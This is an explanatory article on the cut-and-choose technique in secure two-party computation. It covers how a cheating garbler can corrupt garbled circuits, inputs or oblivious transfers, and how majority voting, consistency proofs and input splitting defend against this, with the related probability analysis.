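# Cut-and-choose: catching a cheating party by opening a random subset of what it built

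## How the builder of a garbled circuit can cheat, and what opening a random subset does

Cut-and-choose is a cryptographic technique for checking objects that nobody can both inspect and use. One party, the constructor, builds many copies of the object. A second party, the checker, picks some copies at random, and the constructor opens them by revealing everything that went into them. If every opened copy is correct, the checker discards them and uses the unopened ones. In *Cut-and-choose protocol* (Encyclopedia of Cryptography and Security, 2005), Claude Crépeau counts zero-knowledge protocols, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why, among the important examples. He also notes that a small chance of successful cheating usually remains.

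Researchers have studied cut-and-choose most closely in secure two-party computation, where two parties with private inputs x and y want to compute f(x, y) and learn nothing else. Suppose two companies want to know whether both would agree to merge. Each holds one bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and f is the AND of the two bits. A company that answers 0 already knows the result will be 0, so it should learn nothing about the other's answer.

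If the two companies had a trusted third party, they could both send it their bits and get back the result. *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2007) defines security by comparison with this ideal arrangement. A protocol is secure if, for every adversary that attacks the real protocol, there is an adversary in the ideal arrangement that produces an outcome no efficient test can tell apart from the real one. No such guarantee can stop a party from refusing to take part, lying about its own input, or quitting early, perhaps after seeing its own result.

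### Garbling one gate

In the 1980s, Andrew Yao found a way to do without the third party. The two parties first write f as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates joined by wires that each carry a 0 or a 1. The constructor then encrypts ("garbles") the circuit and the checker evaluates it, so the literature also calls them the garbler and the evaluator.

One AND gate is enough for the merger question. Wire U carries the constructor's bit, wire V carries the checker's bit, and wire W carries the output. For each wire the constructor draws two random strings called labels, usually 128 bits long, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. The labels are U0 and U1, V0 and V1, and W0 and W1. The constructor then writes out the truth table of AND with labels in place of bits, and encrypts each row's output label under that row's two input labels.

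| Constructor's bit | Checker's bit | Keys needed for the row | Label inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | U0 and V0 | W0 |
| 0 | 1 | U0 and V1 | W0 |
| 1 | 0 | U1 and V0 | W0 |
| 1 | 1 | U1 and V1 | W1 |

The constructor shuffles the four encrypted rows so that a row's position reveals nothing, then sends them to the checker along with the label for its own bit. If the constructor's answer is no, that label is U0. The checker sees only a random string, so it cannot tell whether the label stands for 0 or 1.

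Suppose the checker also has the label for its own bit, say V1. With U0 and V1, it can decrypt exactly one of the four rows, which gives it W0. The constructor has revealed, for the output wire alone, which label means 0 and which means 1, so the checker can read off the result. In a larger circuit, W0 would instead serve as a key for the next gate, and the checker would work through the whole circuit this way, holding one label per wire without knowing the inner values.

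The constructor's bit stays secret only if the checker has just one label per wire. If the checker's answer were 0 but it held both V0 and V1, it could evaluate the gate again as if it had answered 1, and the result would be the constructor's bit. In a later paper, *Secure Two-Party Computation via Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer*, Lindell and Pinkas explain that the same is true of circuits in general, where the checker can compute only one output because it has only one key per input wire.

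The checker needs V0 or V1 but not both, and it cannot ask for one directly because the request would reveal its input bit. The parties therefore use oblivious transfer, in which the constructor inputs both labels, the checker inputs its bit, and the checker receives the matching label. The constructor does not learn which label the checker received, and the checker learns nothing about the other one. In a simple version, the checker sends two public keys but has the private key for only one. The constructor encrypts V0 under the first key and V1 under the second, and the checker can decrypt only the label it wanted. A dishonest checker could generate both private keys, so protocols that must withstand cheating require it to prove that it did not. The parties run one oblivious transfer for each bit of the checker's input.

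If the constructor is also meant to get a result, the checker has to pass it on. Lindell and Pinkas showed in 2007 how to do this safely. The circuit masks the constructor's result with a random number that the constructor supplied, and attaches a message authentication code, a tag that exposes any change to the masked value. The checker sends both back but cannot read the result and has no real chance of altering it unnoticed.

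### A circuit for the wrong function

Yao's protocol is secure against a semi-honest party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees. It is not secure against a malicious party, which may deviate in any way.

The constructor can cheat in the AND gate by changing only the second row, the one that U0 and V1 open, so that it contains W1 instead of W0. The gate then outputs the checker's bit, whatever the constructor's bit is. A company that constructs the gate this way can learn its rival's private answer without committing itself, by putting in 0 and reading the result. If the rival answered yes, it will also wrongly believe that both sides want to merge.

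The checker can't detect the swap because it decrypts only one row and finds a random string, as it would with an honest gate. The other three rows stay encrypted. The same encryption that protects the constructor's input hides the swap. In a larger circuit, the constructor has many more ways to cheat. It can garble a circuit that outputs the checker's first input bit, or one that is harder to spot from its results, such as the circuit Lindell and Pinkas describe, which computes the agreed function and then flips the answer whenever the checker's first bit is 1.

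One remedy is to make the constructor prove that it garbled the right circuit. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in the 1980s that any protocol for semi-honest parties can be turned into one for malicious parties if each party accompanies its messages with zero-knowledge proofs of honest behaviour. The general version is slow, because the parties must first translate the claim "this message is honest" into a standard hard problem. Jarecki and Shmatikov later designed proofs specifically for garbled gates. Lindell and Pinkas counted about 720 exponentiations (a comparatively slow operation on large numbers) per gate for these proofs, or nearly 24 million for a circuit of 33,000 gates that computes the AES cipher. Garbling the circuit again takes only a few fast encryptions per gate. Cut-and-choose is attractive because the constructor repeats this fast work many times and doesn't have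 to prove anything about the copies that are evaluated.

### Opening a random subset

Once the parties have agreed on a circuit for f, the protocol runs in this order:

1. The constructor garbles the circuit n times, each time from a separate random seed, so that no two copies share a label.
2. It commits to all n copies. By this point the checker has also obtained, through oblivious transfer, the labels for its own input.
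3. The two parties draw at random the k copies that the constructor will open. These are the check copies.
4. The constructor reveals the randomness behind the check copies. The checker rebuilds each one and compares it with what it received. If any copy differs, the checker stops.
5. The checker discards the check copies.
6. The constructor sends the labels for its own input in the remaining e = n − k copies, the evaluation copies, and the checker evaluates them.

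A commitment is a message that fixes a value without revealing it. The sender can later open it, but only to that value. Commonly, the sender hashes the value together with a long random string and publishes the hash, then opens the commitment by publishing the value and the string. In the 2007 protocol, the constructor sends the garbled tables themselves, which fixes them, and commits to the input labels, which the checker must not see yet.

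The order of steps 2 and 3 matters more than anything else in the list. A constructor that knew the draw in advance could build the k check copies honestly, build every other copy to compute whatever it liked, and pass the inspection every time. Committing first forces it to choose which copies to spoil before it knows which will be opened.

Lindell and Pinkas have the two parties toss coins together to choose which circuits to open, rather than letting the checker choose alone, because their security proof needs it. They remark that earlier uses of cut-and-choose on garbled circuits had overlooked this issue. The checker first commits to a random string, the constructor replies with its own random string, and the checker then opens its commitment. The two strings combined determine which circuits to open. Neither party can steer the choice, because the checker's string is fixed before it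 sees the constructor's, and the constructor replies without knowing the checker's.

Opening a copy reveals nothing about the constructor's input x, because the copy contains labels for both values of every wire and x is not used until step 6. An opened copy can't be safely used afterwards, because the checker now knows which label stands for 0 and which for 1 on every wire. If the constructor sent its input labels for that copy, the checker could read x from them. Stopping in step 4 doesn't reveal the checker's input, because the checker doesn't use it to rebuild a circuit. The constructor learns only that it was caught.

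The argument rests on three conditions. The constructor must fix every copy before the draw. It must be unable to predict the draw. And opening must settle whether a copy is good. For the circuit itself, garbled circuits meet the third condition about as well as anything could: given the seed, garbling is a deterministic computation, so a copy either matches the rebuilt one bit for bit or does not, and the checker needs no judgement to tell. (The labels that enter a circuit from outside need checks of their own.)

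Cut-and-choose does not assume that the copies fail independently. Redundancy in engineering does depend on this, since an aircraft with three flight computers is safer than an aircraft with one only to the extent that the computers don't all fail for the same reason. In cut-and-choose, the constructor may plan all the bad copies together, give them the same flaw, and place them wherever it likes. Suppose it builds ten copies, three of them bad, and the parties open five at random. There are 252 ways to choose five copies out of ten, and 21 of those avoid all three bad ones, so the constructor escapes detection with probability 1/12. This probability is the same for any three copies and any flaw, because it depends only on the random choice of which copies to open, which the constructor cannot influence.

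By the same arithmetic, if the constructor spoils a single copy and the parties open half of the copies, the bad one stays unopened half the time. Opening a random subset makes it unlikely that many bad copies survive, but it cannot guarantee that none do, so the checker also needs a rule for what to do when the evaluation copies give different answers.

### From cake to circuits

The name comes from a way of dividing a cake between two people, in which one cuts and the other chooses. The cutter divides the cake evenly because the other person then picks a piece. *Pie cutting algorithm* (Silver, 1996) quotes a remark by Tim May to the Cypherpunks mailing list that this result is central to many cryptographic protocols, though not always visibly. The analogy is imperfect because the cake-cutter has no hidden flaw to conceal and nobody throws away the piece they inspected.

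Michael Rabin introduced the idea to cryptography in a digital signature scheme he presented in 1977. In Rabin's scheme, the signer draws 2m secret keys and publishes a value for each that lets others recognise it later. To sign a message, the signer encrypts a digest of it under all 2m keys. The recipient picks m of the keys at random, the signer reveals them, and the recipient checks the corresponding parts of the signature. If the two later disagree, an arbiter checks all 2m parts and upholds the signature if more than m are valid. A signer who wants to disown the message must therefore make exactly m parts valid and hope the recipient picks those. With m = 10, the chance of this is 1 in 184,756. The recipient can run the check only once because a second draw would expose more keys, much as a garbled circuit can't be used after it has been opened.

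In a note on *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function* (2010), Leslie Lamport recalls that Rabin's scheme was more practical than his own, from about 1975, but had drawbacks that limited its use. Crépeau also gives Rabin's 1977 work as the first cut-and-choose protocol. But he describes the check differently, as a test that a number is the product of two primes of a certain form, which does not match the signature scheme that textbooks give under Rabin's name.

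David Chaum carried the idea over to circuits. In his mid-1980s paper *Demonstrating that a Public Predicate can be Satisfied*, he credits Rabin with the step in which one party commits to encrypted values and the other then chooses what to see. The paper's epigraph is a 1977 exchange in which Rabin concedes that some doubt remains but calls it "provably, negligibly small".

Chaum's own protocol is much like a garbled circuit. A prover claims to know a secret input that makes a public circuit output 1. It shuffles and encrypts the truth table of every gate. The verifier then asks it either to open all the tables, which shows that they are correct, or to open a single row from each, which shows that the rows fit together into a valid computation. A prover without such an input can prepare for one request but not both, so it passes a round with probability at most 1/2, and s rounds with probability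 at most 2^-s, as long as it cannot solve the hard problem that the encryption relies on in the time allowed.

Cut-and-choose for Yao's circuits circulated informally before anyone proved it secure. The version known in the early 2000s was vague on details that determined whether the protocol was secure. Mohassel and Franklin, among others, had published protocols built on it, but Lindell and Pinkas judged that the earlier papers lacked full proofs and needed considerable changes before they could be proved secure. Their own 2007 paper, by their account, was the first to show how to apply cut-and-choose to Yao's protocol properly and to prove the result secure. In it, the checker opens about half of the circuits and takes the majority output of the rest. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of protocols for secure computation, still describe cut-and-choose as a widely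 used way to protect garbled circuits against malicious parties.

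## Opening a fixed share and trusting the majority

Under the simplest rule, the checker evaluates every copy that stayed closed and outputs the majority value. To change the output, the constructor must spoil enough copies to change the majority value, but each additional spoiled copy makes the draw more likely to expose it. Protocols usually aim to keep the constructor's chance of cheating successfully at or below 2^-40, about one in a trillion, however much computing power it has.

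Correct copies of one circuit, run on the same inputs, always give the same output, so a single disagreement proves that the constructor cheated. The checker still takes the majority output, because stopping as soon as two outputs differ can reveal the checker's input.

### Why the checker must not abort

In the merger example, suppose the constructor enters 0, so a correct copy outputs 0 whatever the checker enters. The constructor garbles every copy correctly except one. The faulty copy outputs 1 if the checker's bit is 0, and 0, the right answer, if the checker's bit is 1.

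If the parties open half of the copies, the odd one stays closed half of the time. When it stays closed and the rival answered no, the checker finds a single 1 among the 0s and aborts. If the rival answered yes, all the outputs agree and the checker carries on. The constructor therefore learns its rival's answer from whether the checker aborts, although it entered 0 and should have learned nothing.

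The same trick works on longer inputs. *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* (Lindell, 2015) describes a circuit that outputs random garbage if the first bit of the checker's input is 0 and otherwise computes the agreed function. The constructor can instead test any yes-or-no condition on the checker's input that a circuit can compute, such as whether a bid is above a million.

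Opening more copies is a poor defence against this. If the parties opened all but two copies, the one bad copy would stay closed with probability 2/n, and they would need about two trillion copies to bring that down to 2^-40.

An abort after evaluation depends on the checker's input, unlike an abort during the inspection. Under the majority rule, the checker outputs 0 and behaves identically in both versions of the merger story, so the constructor learns nothing from its one bad copy.

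The drawback is that the checker knows the constructor cheated but, as Lindell remarks, can do nothing about it. It can't safely complain afterwards either. Lindell and Pinkas pointed out in 2007 that, in a related attack on Mohassel and Franklin's protocol, a checker that complained would reveal one of its input bits. By the same reasoning, refusing to deal with the constructor again would leak the bit just as surely as aborting would.

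Copies that fail to evaluate must be treated like copies that give a wrong answer. In the 2007 protocol, the checker was to abort if it could not decrypt an evaluation copy. Taken literally, that instruction reintroduces the leak, because the constructor can corrupt a gate row that the checker reaches only when a certain input bit is 0. In their 2011 protocol, Lindell and Pinkas have the checker record a blank output for such a copy and go on to the vote.

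### The case for a vote

Under the majority rule, once the checker has evaluated the copies, it only has to count their outputs and take the majority. It needs no further message from the constructor and no way to prove to anyone that the constructor cheated.

The cryptography around the vote can be equally simple. Lindell and Pinkas built their 2007 protocol from oblivious transfer, commitments and symmetric encryption, so it doesn't depend on one particular hard problem in number theory. Their proof doesn't require a hash function to be perfectly random or a trusted party to publish a random string in advance. If somebody broke the oblivious transfer scheme, the parties could replace it and keep the rest of the protocol. Only the oblivious transfers use slow public-key operations. The number of these operations depends on the length of the checker's input and on the security level, so a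 larger circuit adds only fast symmetric operations.

In the 2007 protocol, the amount of data the parties exchange also doesn't depend directly on the length of the output. It grows as n|C| + n²ℓ, where |C| is the number of gates in the circuit and ℓ is the length of the constructor's input. The first term is for the n garbled circuits, and the second is for commitments that hold the constructor to one input across all of them. An output bit adds only the data for the gates that compute it, because the checker only compares the outputs. This matters for functions with long results, such as sorting a list or encrypting a file.

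The drawback is the number of copies. Lindell estimates that a protocol with 128 copies takes about 128 times as much work as Yao's protocol for semi-honest parties, so the appeal of the majority rule depends on how few copies are enough.

### How often the constructor wins the vote

Suppose the constructor builds n copies, b of them bad, and the parties open k at random and evaluate the other e = n − k. The check passes only if all k opened copies come from the n − b good ones. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, this happens with probability

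C(n − b, k) / C(n, k).

When the check passes, all b bad copies are among the e that the checker evaluates. The constructor wins if at least half of those e copies are bad, that is, if b ≥ e/2. Ties count as wins for the constructor because a checker with equal votes for two answers cannot tell which is right.

A cheating constructor's best plan is always to spoil just enough copies to win the vote. In the earlier example of ten copies with five opened, that means spoiling three, which pass with probability 21/252, or 1/12. Two bad copies would pass more often, with probability 56/252, or 2/9, but would lose the vote 3 to 2. Four would also win the vote, but would pass with probability only 6/252, or 1/42.

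Taking the bad copies one at a time gives the same 1/12. Five of the ten copies stay closed, so the first bad copy escapes opening with probability 5/10. If it does, four of the other nine copies stay closed, so the second escapes with probability 4/9, and the third then escapes with probability 3/8. Multiplying the three gives 60/720, or 1/12. Each probability is lower than the one before because the earlier bad copies have used up closed places.

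With many copies, half of them opened, the constructor needs b = n/4 bad copies. The first escapes opening with probability 1/2, and the chance falls for each later one, given that the earlier ones escaped, to about 1/3 for the last. The probability that all of them escape is therefore less than 2^(-n/4).

To find out how much worse, it helps to count the ways of placing the bad copies instead of the ways of drawing the opened ones. There are C(n, b) ways to place b bad copies among n, and C(e, b) of them put every bad copy in a closed place, so the check passes with probability C(e, b) / C(n, b). This is the same number as before. Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for factorials, shows that C(m, pm) grows roughly as 2^(m·H(p)), where

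H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With e = n/2 and b = n/4, the bad copies fill half of the closed places. The numerator grows as 2^(0.5n) because H(1/2) is 1, and the denominator grows as 2^(0.811n) because H(1/4) is 0.811. The constructor therefore wins with probability about 2^(-0.311n), which is the bound Lindell and Pinkas gave in 2011.

### What a tie costs

Lindell and Pinkas conclude that 128 copies are enough for 2^-40. But 0.311 × 128 is 39.8, slightly short of 40, and at this size the exact probability depends on how ties are handled.

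The parties open 64 of the 128 copies and evaluate the other 64. If the constructor spoils 32 copies and none of them is opened, the vote ties at 32 to 32. The probability that none is opened is C(96, 64) / C(128, 64), or 2^-39.55, about 1 in 800 billion, which narrowly misses the target. If the constructor wins only with a majority, it must spoil 33 copies, and its chance falls to 2^-41.14, about 1 in 2.4 trillion, which meets the target.

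The two figures differ by a factor of exactly three. Once 32 bad copies are among the unopened ones, 96 copies remain, of which only 32 will stay unopened, so the 33rd bad copy escapes with probability 1/3. The parties can avoid ties by opening 65 copies instead of 64. The checker then evaluates 63, and the constructor needs 32 of those to be bad, which happens with probability 2^-40.55, low enough that no extra copies are needed.

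Far fewer copies are enough if the aim is only to deter cheating. Some protocols are designed against "covert" adversaries, which may cheat in any way but are caught with a stated probability. Lindell and Pinkas proved that in their 2011 protocol, the constructor can cheat without being caught with probability at most 2^(-n/4 + 1) with n copies, even when n is small. With 50 copies this is 2^-11.5, or about 1 in 2,900. An earlier protocol, designed for covert adversaries, used 50 copies to catch a cheater 98% of the time. According to Lindell, the 2011 protocol needs 24 copies for a 99% chance of catching a cheater.

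### Which share to open

Opening half of the copies is a natural choice but not quite the best one. If the parties open more, each bad copy is harder to hide. But the checker then evaluates fewer copies, so the constructor needs fewer bad ones to win the vote. The formula above shows how the two effects balance when n is large:

| Share opened | Share the constructor must spoil | Its chance of winning |
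|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 2^(-0.281n) |
| 50% | 25% | 2^(-0.311n) |
| 60% | 20% | 2^(-0.322n) |
| 70% | 15% | 2^(-0.310n) |
| 80% | 10% | 2^(-0.269n) |

If the constructor must spoil a share β, the parties leave a share 2β closed, and the exponent is H(β) − 2β. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − β)/β = 4, so β is one fifth and the best share to open is 60%. The constructor's chance then shrinks as (4/5)^n.

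Lindell reports that shelat and Shen showed in 2011 that opening 60% of the copies is optimal for any protocol that opens a fixed share and takes the majority of the rest. They gave the bound as 2^(-0.32n), which reduces the number of copies needed for 2^-40 from 128, when 50% are opened, to 125. The saving is small because the bound changes little near the optimal share. Ties matter here too, because with 75 copies opened and 50 evaluated, 25 bad copies tie the vote and all go unopened with probability 2^-39.90, while 26 win the vote and all go unopened with probability 2^-41.90.

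Opening 60% of the copies instead of half adds computation, because checking a copy takes more work than evaluating it. Lindell and Pinkas count four encryptions per gate to rebuild a copy for checking and one to evaluate it. By that count, the two parties together perform 832 encryptions per gate for 128 copies with half opened, and 850 for 125 copies with 60% opened. The constructor sends about 2% less data, but the two parties do about 2% more computation. Lindell therefore says that opening 60% isn't necessarily better and that the answer may depend on the system.

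### From 680 copies to 125

Proving that so few copies were enough took several years. In the conference version of their 2007 paper, Lindell and Pinkas showed that the constructor's chance of cheating successfully falls exponentially as the number of copies, n, grows, but they did not work out how fast. The proof in the full version gives about 2^(-n/17), so the parties would need 680 copies to reach 2^-40.

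Most of the gap between 680 and 128 comes from how the proof works. To show that the real protocol is as safe as an ideal one with a trusted third party, the proof has to describe a simulator, a procedure that interacts with the cheating constructor, determines the constructor's input, and sends that input to the trusted party. The simulator in the 2007 proof runs the constructor until it has opened the check copies, then rewinds it to just before the draw and runs it again with a new draw.

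The simulator learns the constructor's input from copies that were check copies in the first run and evaluation copies in the second. When the constructor opens such a copy in the first run, the simulator sees which label stands for 0 and which for 1 on each wire. It can then use the labels the constructor sends in the second run to determine the constructor's input in that copy.

In the 2007 protocol, a separate coin toss for each copy decides whether to open it, so a copy switches roles in this way with probability 1/4. The simulator needs n/8 such copies, half the expected number. Lindell and Pinkas used the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of coin tosses strays from its average, to show that the simulator gets too few with probability below 2 · 2^(-n/17). The 17 therefore reflects how often the simulator gets too few copies and doesn't correspond to any strategy a cheating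 constructor could follow.

In 2009 Pinkas and three other researchers implemented the protocol and conjectured that its error probability with n copies was 2^(-n/4), lower than the proven bound. They ran it with 160 copies, the number the conjecture requires for 2^-40. Two years later Lindell and Pinkas reported that nobody had proved the conjecture.

Lindell and Pinkas's 2011 protocol makes it easier for the simulator to find the constructor's input. The constructor must prove in zero knowledge that it uses the same input in all the evaluation copies. This is a "proof of knowledge", so a simulator that can rewind the constructor can extract the secret behind it. The simulator no longer has to collect copies that switch roles between two draws, and the security of the vote depends on the chance that enough bad copies escape the check. The 2^(-0.311n) bound and the figure of 128 copies therefore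 come from the 2011 paper, where Lindell and Pinkas present them as an improvement on their earlier work. Lindell also credits them to that paper.

The improvement required giving up the general assumptions. The 2011 protocol relies on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which holds that, in certain mathematical groups, nobody who sees only g^a and g^b can efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random element. The constructor derives the labels for its own input from such powers, so it can prove efficiently that it used the same input in every copy. The protocol also uses cut-and-choose oblivious transfer, which ties the delivery of the checker's labels to the random choice of copies to open, and the version that Lindell and Pinkas built rests on the same assumption. The case for the majority rule therefore draws on two protocols, one with general assumptions and a proof that calls for 680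 copies, and one with 128 copies and a specific assumption. The counting argument needs no assumption about what is hard to compute, but it covers only copies whose circuits are wrong. The vote means little unless both parties use the same inputs in every copy and the checker receives the right labels.

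## Cheating that the opened circuits do not reveal

A constructor can cheat even if every circuit it garbles is correct, because it supplies more than circuits. It puts the checker's labels into the oblivious transfers, and it sends the labels for its own input after the inspection. If both parties are to get a result, the constructor must also receive its own result safely. *Garbled Circuits Checking Garbled Circuits* (Mohassel and Riva, 2013) lists these as the three well-known issues that cut-and-choose on the circuits leaves open.

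Lindell and Pinkas warned in 2007 that a constructor may be able to cheat even within one copy by building a circuit that opens with two different sets of labels, one correct and one incorrect. It could then reveal the correct set if the copy is checked and send the incorrect set if it is evaluated. The constructor must therefore commit to the labels as well as the garbled tables before the draw.

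### Different inputs in different copies

Suppose the constructor has three bits a1, a2 and a3, the checker has b1, b2 and b3, and the constructor should learn a1b1 ⊕ a2b2 ⊕ a3b3, where ⊕ is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1. An honest constructor selects some of the checker's bits and learns whether an odd number of those are 1.

shelat and Shen (2013), in *Fast Two-Party Secure Computation with Minimal Assumptions*, use this function to show what inconsistent inputs can reveal. The constructor enters 100 in a third of the evaluation copies, 010 in another third and 001 in the rest. These copies output b1, b2 and b3 respectively, so the majority output is the value that at least two of the checker's bits share. If the checker's bits are 1, 1 and 0, two thirds of the copies output 1, and the constructor learns that most of the bits are 1. No single input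 would give it that answer. Every circuit is correct, so the inspection passes however many copies the parties open.

A checker that could do the same would learn even more, because it sees the output of every copy. If the function multiplies two long inputs bit by bit and adds up the products, the checker could enter a single 1 in a different position in each copy and learn one bit of the constructor's input from each. The parties can easily prevent this by using one oblivious transfer per bit of the checker's input to deliver the labels for all copies, so that the checker chooses each bit only once.

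The constructor makes its own labels and sends them directly, so it is harder to ensure that it uses the same input in every copy. In the 2007 protocol, it commits to these labels in pairs of lists, with n pairs for every input wire. In each pair, one list holds the 0 label from every copy and the other holds the 1 label from every copy. Each list starts with a commitment to its bit, and the constructor puts the two lists in random order.

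The parties then toss coins twice, once to choose which circuits to open and once to choose which pairs of lists to open:

- In an opened pair, the constructor reveals which list stands for 0 and opens the labels that belong to check copies. The checker has those circuits in full, so it can confirm that each label means what its list claims.
- In an unopened pair, the constructor opens the labels for the evaluation copies in one list only, the one for its actual input bit, and doesn't reveal which bit that is. The checker confirms that all the unopened pairs yield the same labels.

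To enter 0 in one copy and 1 in another, the constructor needs a mixed list in every unopened pair. If an opened pair contains a mixed list and the copies concerned are check copies, the checker sees the mixture. A few inconsistent copies can't change the majority output, so the constructor would have to hide many of them.

The method uses only fast operations, but it uses many of them. The 2009 implementation by Pinkas and three other researchers used 160 circuits and 128 input bits. Lindell and Pinkas later put the number of commitments for those values at 160² × 128, or 3,276,800. The formula in their 2007 paper gives about twice as many, 6,594,560, because it counts both lists in each pair and the extra commitment at the head of each list. Mohassel and Riva put the extra communication for 130 circuits and 500 input bits at hundreds of megabytes.

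In 2007 Lindell and Pinkas considered using a single pair of lists per wire, with a zero-knowledge proof that all the labels come from the same list. They rejected this approach because it needed too many slow public-key operations. Their 2011 protocol uses this kind of proof but gives the labels a structure that makes the proof short.

The constructor draws two secret exponents, a₀ and a₁, for each of its input wires, and one secret exponent, r_j, for each copy j. It derives the wire's labels in copy j from g^(a₀·r_j) and g^(a₁·r_j), where g is a fixed element of the group. Before it knows which copies will be opened, it publishes g^(a₀) and g^(a₁) for every wire and g^(r_j) for every copy. With 128 input bits and 128 copies, these 384 values fix all 32,768 labels.

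To open copy j, the constructor reveals r_j. The checker raises the published values to that power and computes the labels itself, so the constructor can't substitute others. The labels in the remaining copies stay hidden because they depend on other exponents. For each evaluation copy, the constructor sends one value per wire, g^(a₀·r_j) or g^(a₁·r_j), depending on its input bit. It also proves in zero knowledge that all the values for a given wire use the same exponent, either a₀ or a₁.

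Lindell and Pinkas note that the published values alone don't quite fix the encryption keys. The keys are shorter strings that a hash function with a random seed extracts from the group elements, and two group elements can give the same string. The constructor therefore has to send the seed, too, before it learns which copies it must open.

The commitments disappear, but the protocol now depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption and on exponentiations for every input bit in every copy. Two methods from 2013 avoid both. In shelat and Shen's method, the checker obtains a short hash of the constructor's input in every evaluation copy and compares the hashes. The constructor must commit to its inputs before the parties pick the hash function at random, since otherwise it could look for two inputs with the same hash. It also pads its input with random bits so that the hash reveals nothing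 about the input.

Mohassel and Riva instead have the checker garble its own small circuits, which the constructor evaluates on the constructor's input. The constructor gets its labels for these circuits through oblivious transfer, so it, too, has to choose each bit once for all copies. The parties then compare the outputs with those of matching small circuits inside the constructor's copies. The number of operations in both methods grows with n rather than n². The second method needs an extra oblivious transfer for each bit of the constructor's input, which shelat and Shen cite as a drawback.

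### A garbage label in the oblivious transfer

In the merger example, V0 and V1 are the labels for the checker's answer. Suppose the constructor garbles every copy correctly but puts a random string into the oblivious transfer in place of V0. When it opens the check copies, it reveals the real V0 and V1, so they all pass.

If the rival answered yes, it receives V1 for every evaluation copy and finishes as usual. If it answered no, it receives garbage, can't decrypt any of the evaluation copies, and has no outputs to count. The constructor learns the answer by seeing whether the rival finishes. This attack, known as selective failure, succeeds with certainty, unlike the leak through a single odd copy. The majority rule does not prevent it because all the evaluation copies fail together.

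shelat and Shen credit Mohassel and Franklin, along with Kiraz and Schoenmakers, with pointing the problem out. Yet Mohassel and Franklin's own protocol was open to an attack of this kind, which, as Lindell and Pinkas noted, the repair in the 2007 protocol would also prevent.

The repair is to split each bit of the checker's input into s random bits whose XOR equals the original. The circuit gets s input wires in place of one and combines them, and the parties run an oblivious transfer for each. With three wires, a 0 becomes 000, 011, 101 or 110, and a 1 becomes 111, 100, 010 or 001, each with equal probability. The table shows how often the checker gets stuck if the constructor replaces the label for 1 with garbage on some of the wires:

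| Wires with a garbage label for 1 | Checker's bit is 0 | Checker's bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| All three | 3/4 | 1 |

As long as one wire is intact, failure is equally likely for both values, so it reveals nothing. Even if the constructor spoils all s wires, the two failure probabilities differ by only 2^(-s+1), or about one in 550 billion when s = 40.

Splitting 128 bits 40 ways takes 5,120 oblivious transfers. The parties can avoid many of these by using the same random bits for several input bits, but Lindell and Pinkas show that this is risky. Suppose the first input bit is the XOR of random bits 1 to s, and the second is the XOR of random bits 2 to s + 1. Each input bit is well protected on its own, but when the two are XORed, random bits 2 to s cancel and only random bits 1 and s + 1 remain. The constructor can spoil the label for the value 1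 on those two wires. If the checker finishes, the constructor learns that both random bits were 0, so the checker's two input bits are equal.

To prevent this, the XOR of any selection of input bits must still involve at least s random bits. Lindell and Pinkas prove that this condition is sufficient, and that assigning the random bits to the input bits at random almost always meets it with max(4m, 8s) random bits for m input bits. For 128 input bits and s = 40, this requires 512 transfers. shelat and Shen use an error-correcting code to reduce the number of transfers to as little as a quarter of the original, but the reduction requires long inputs. By their formula, 1,024 input bits need at most 1,554 transfers instead of 4,096, while 128 input bits may need 535 instead of 512.

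Lindell and Pinkas took a different approach in 2011. The attack works because the constructor hands over the checker's labels twice, once through the oblivious transfer and once when it opens the check copies, and the two sets need not match. Cut-and-choose oblivious transfer delivers them in one step. For each of the checker's input wires, it works as follows:

1. The constructor enters a pair of labels for each of the n copies.
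2. The checker enters its input bit and a set J containing exactly half of the copies.
3. For the copies in J, which become the check copies, the checker receives both labels.
4. For the other copies, it receives only the label for its input bit. The constructor learns neither the bit nor J.

The checker then tests the copies in J with the labels it received in the transfer. If the constructor enters garbage in a few copies, the other copies outvote them. If it enters garbage in many, J almost certainly includes some of them, and the checker catches it. The constructor still has to reveal its own labels in the check copies, so the checker announces J after receiving all the circuits. To prove that it isn't claiming extra copies, the checker sends back both labels on its first input wire for each copy in J. It could not know both labels for any other copy.

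The construction uses an earlier oblivious transfer protocol by Peikert and others, in which the two parties share four group elements g₀, g₁, h₀ and h₁, where h₀ is a power of g₀ and h₁ is a power of g₁. The receiver can decrypt both of the sender's messages if the two exponents are equal, but only one if they differ. Peikert and his colleagues used equal exponents only in their security proof. In the 2011 protocol, the checker sets up equal exponents for the check copies and different ones for the evaluation copies, and the constructor can't tell which is which. The checker has to prove in zero knowledge that half of the copies have different exponents, since otherwise it could obtain both labels in every copy.

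The same J must also apply to every input wire. If it didn't, the checker could get both labels on some wires of an evaluation copy and compute the function for more than one input. The parties therefore run the setup once and use it for all wires.

This avoids enlarging the checker's input, but the transfers account for about three quarters of the protocol's exponentiations. Splitting became more attractive again when researchers found ways to extend a small number of oblivious transfers to a large number using only hashing. Mohassel and Riva combine splitting with such an extension and with a garbling method in which XOR gates are free, so the additional transfers and gates add little work. Their security argument for the extension treats the hash function as perfectly random, an assumption the 2007 protocol does not need.

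### Returning the constructor's result

In the 2007 protocol, the checker passes the constructor's result back masked and tagged. For this, the constructor enters three extra random numbers p, a and b, and the circuit gives the checker

α = p + f₁ and β = aα + b,

where f₁ is the constructor's result and the arithmetic is in a finite field. The checker sends both numbers back. The constructor accepts them if β = aα + b, and then subtracts p from α.

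The random p hides f₁. To pass off another value α′, the checker would need its tag, aα′ + b. The numbers it has seen fit every possible value of a, each with a different b, so it can only guess. In a field with 2^40 elements, the guess succeeds with probability 2^-40. But every copy needs extra gates to compute the tag.

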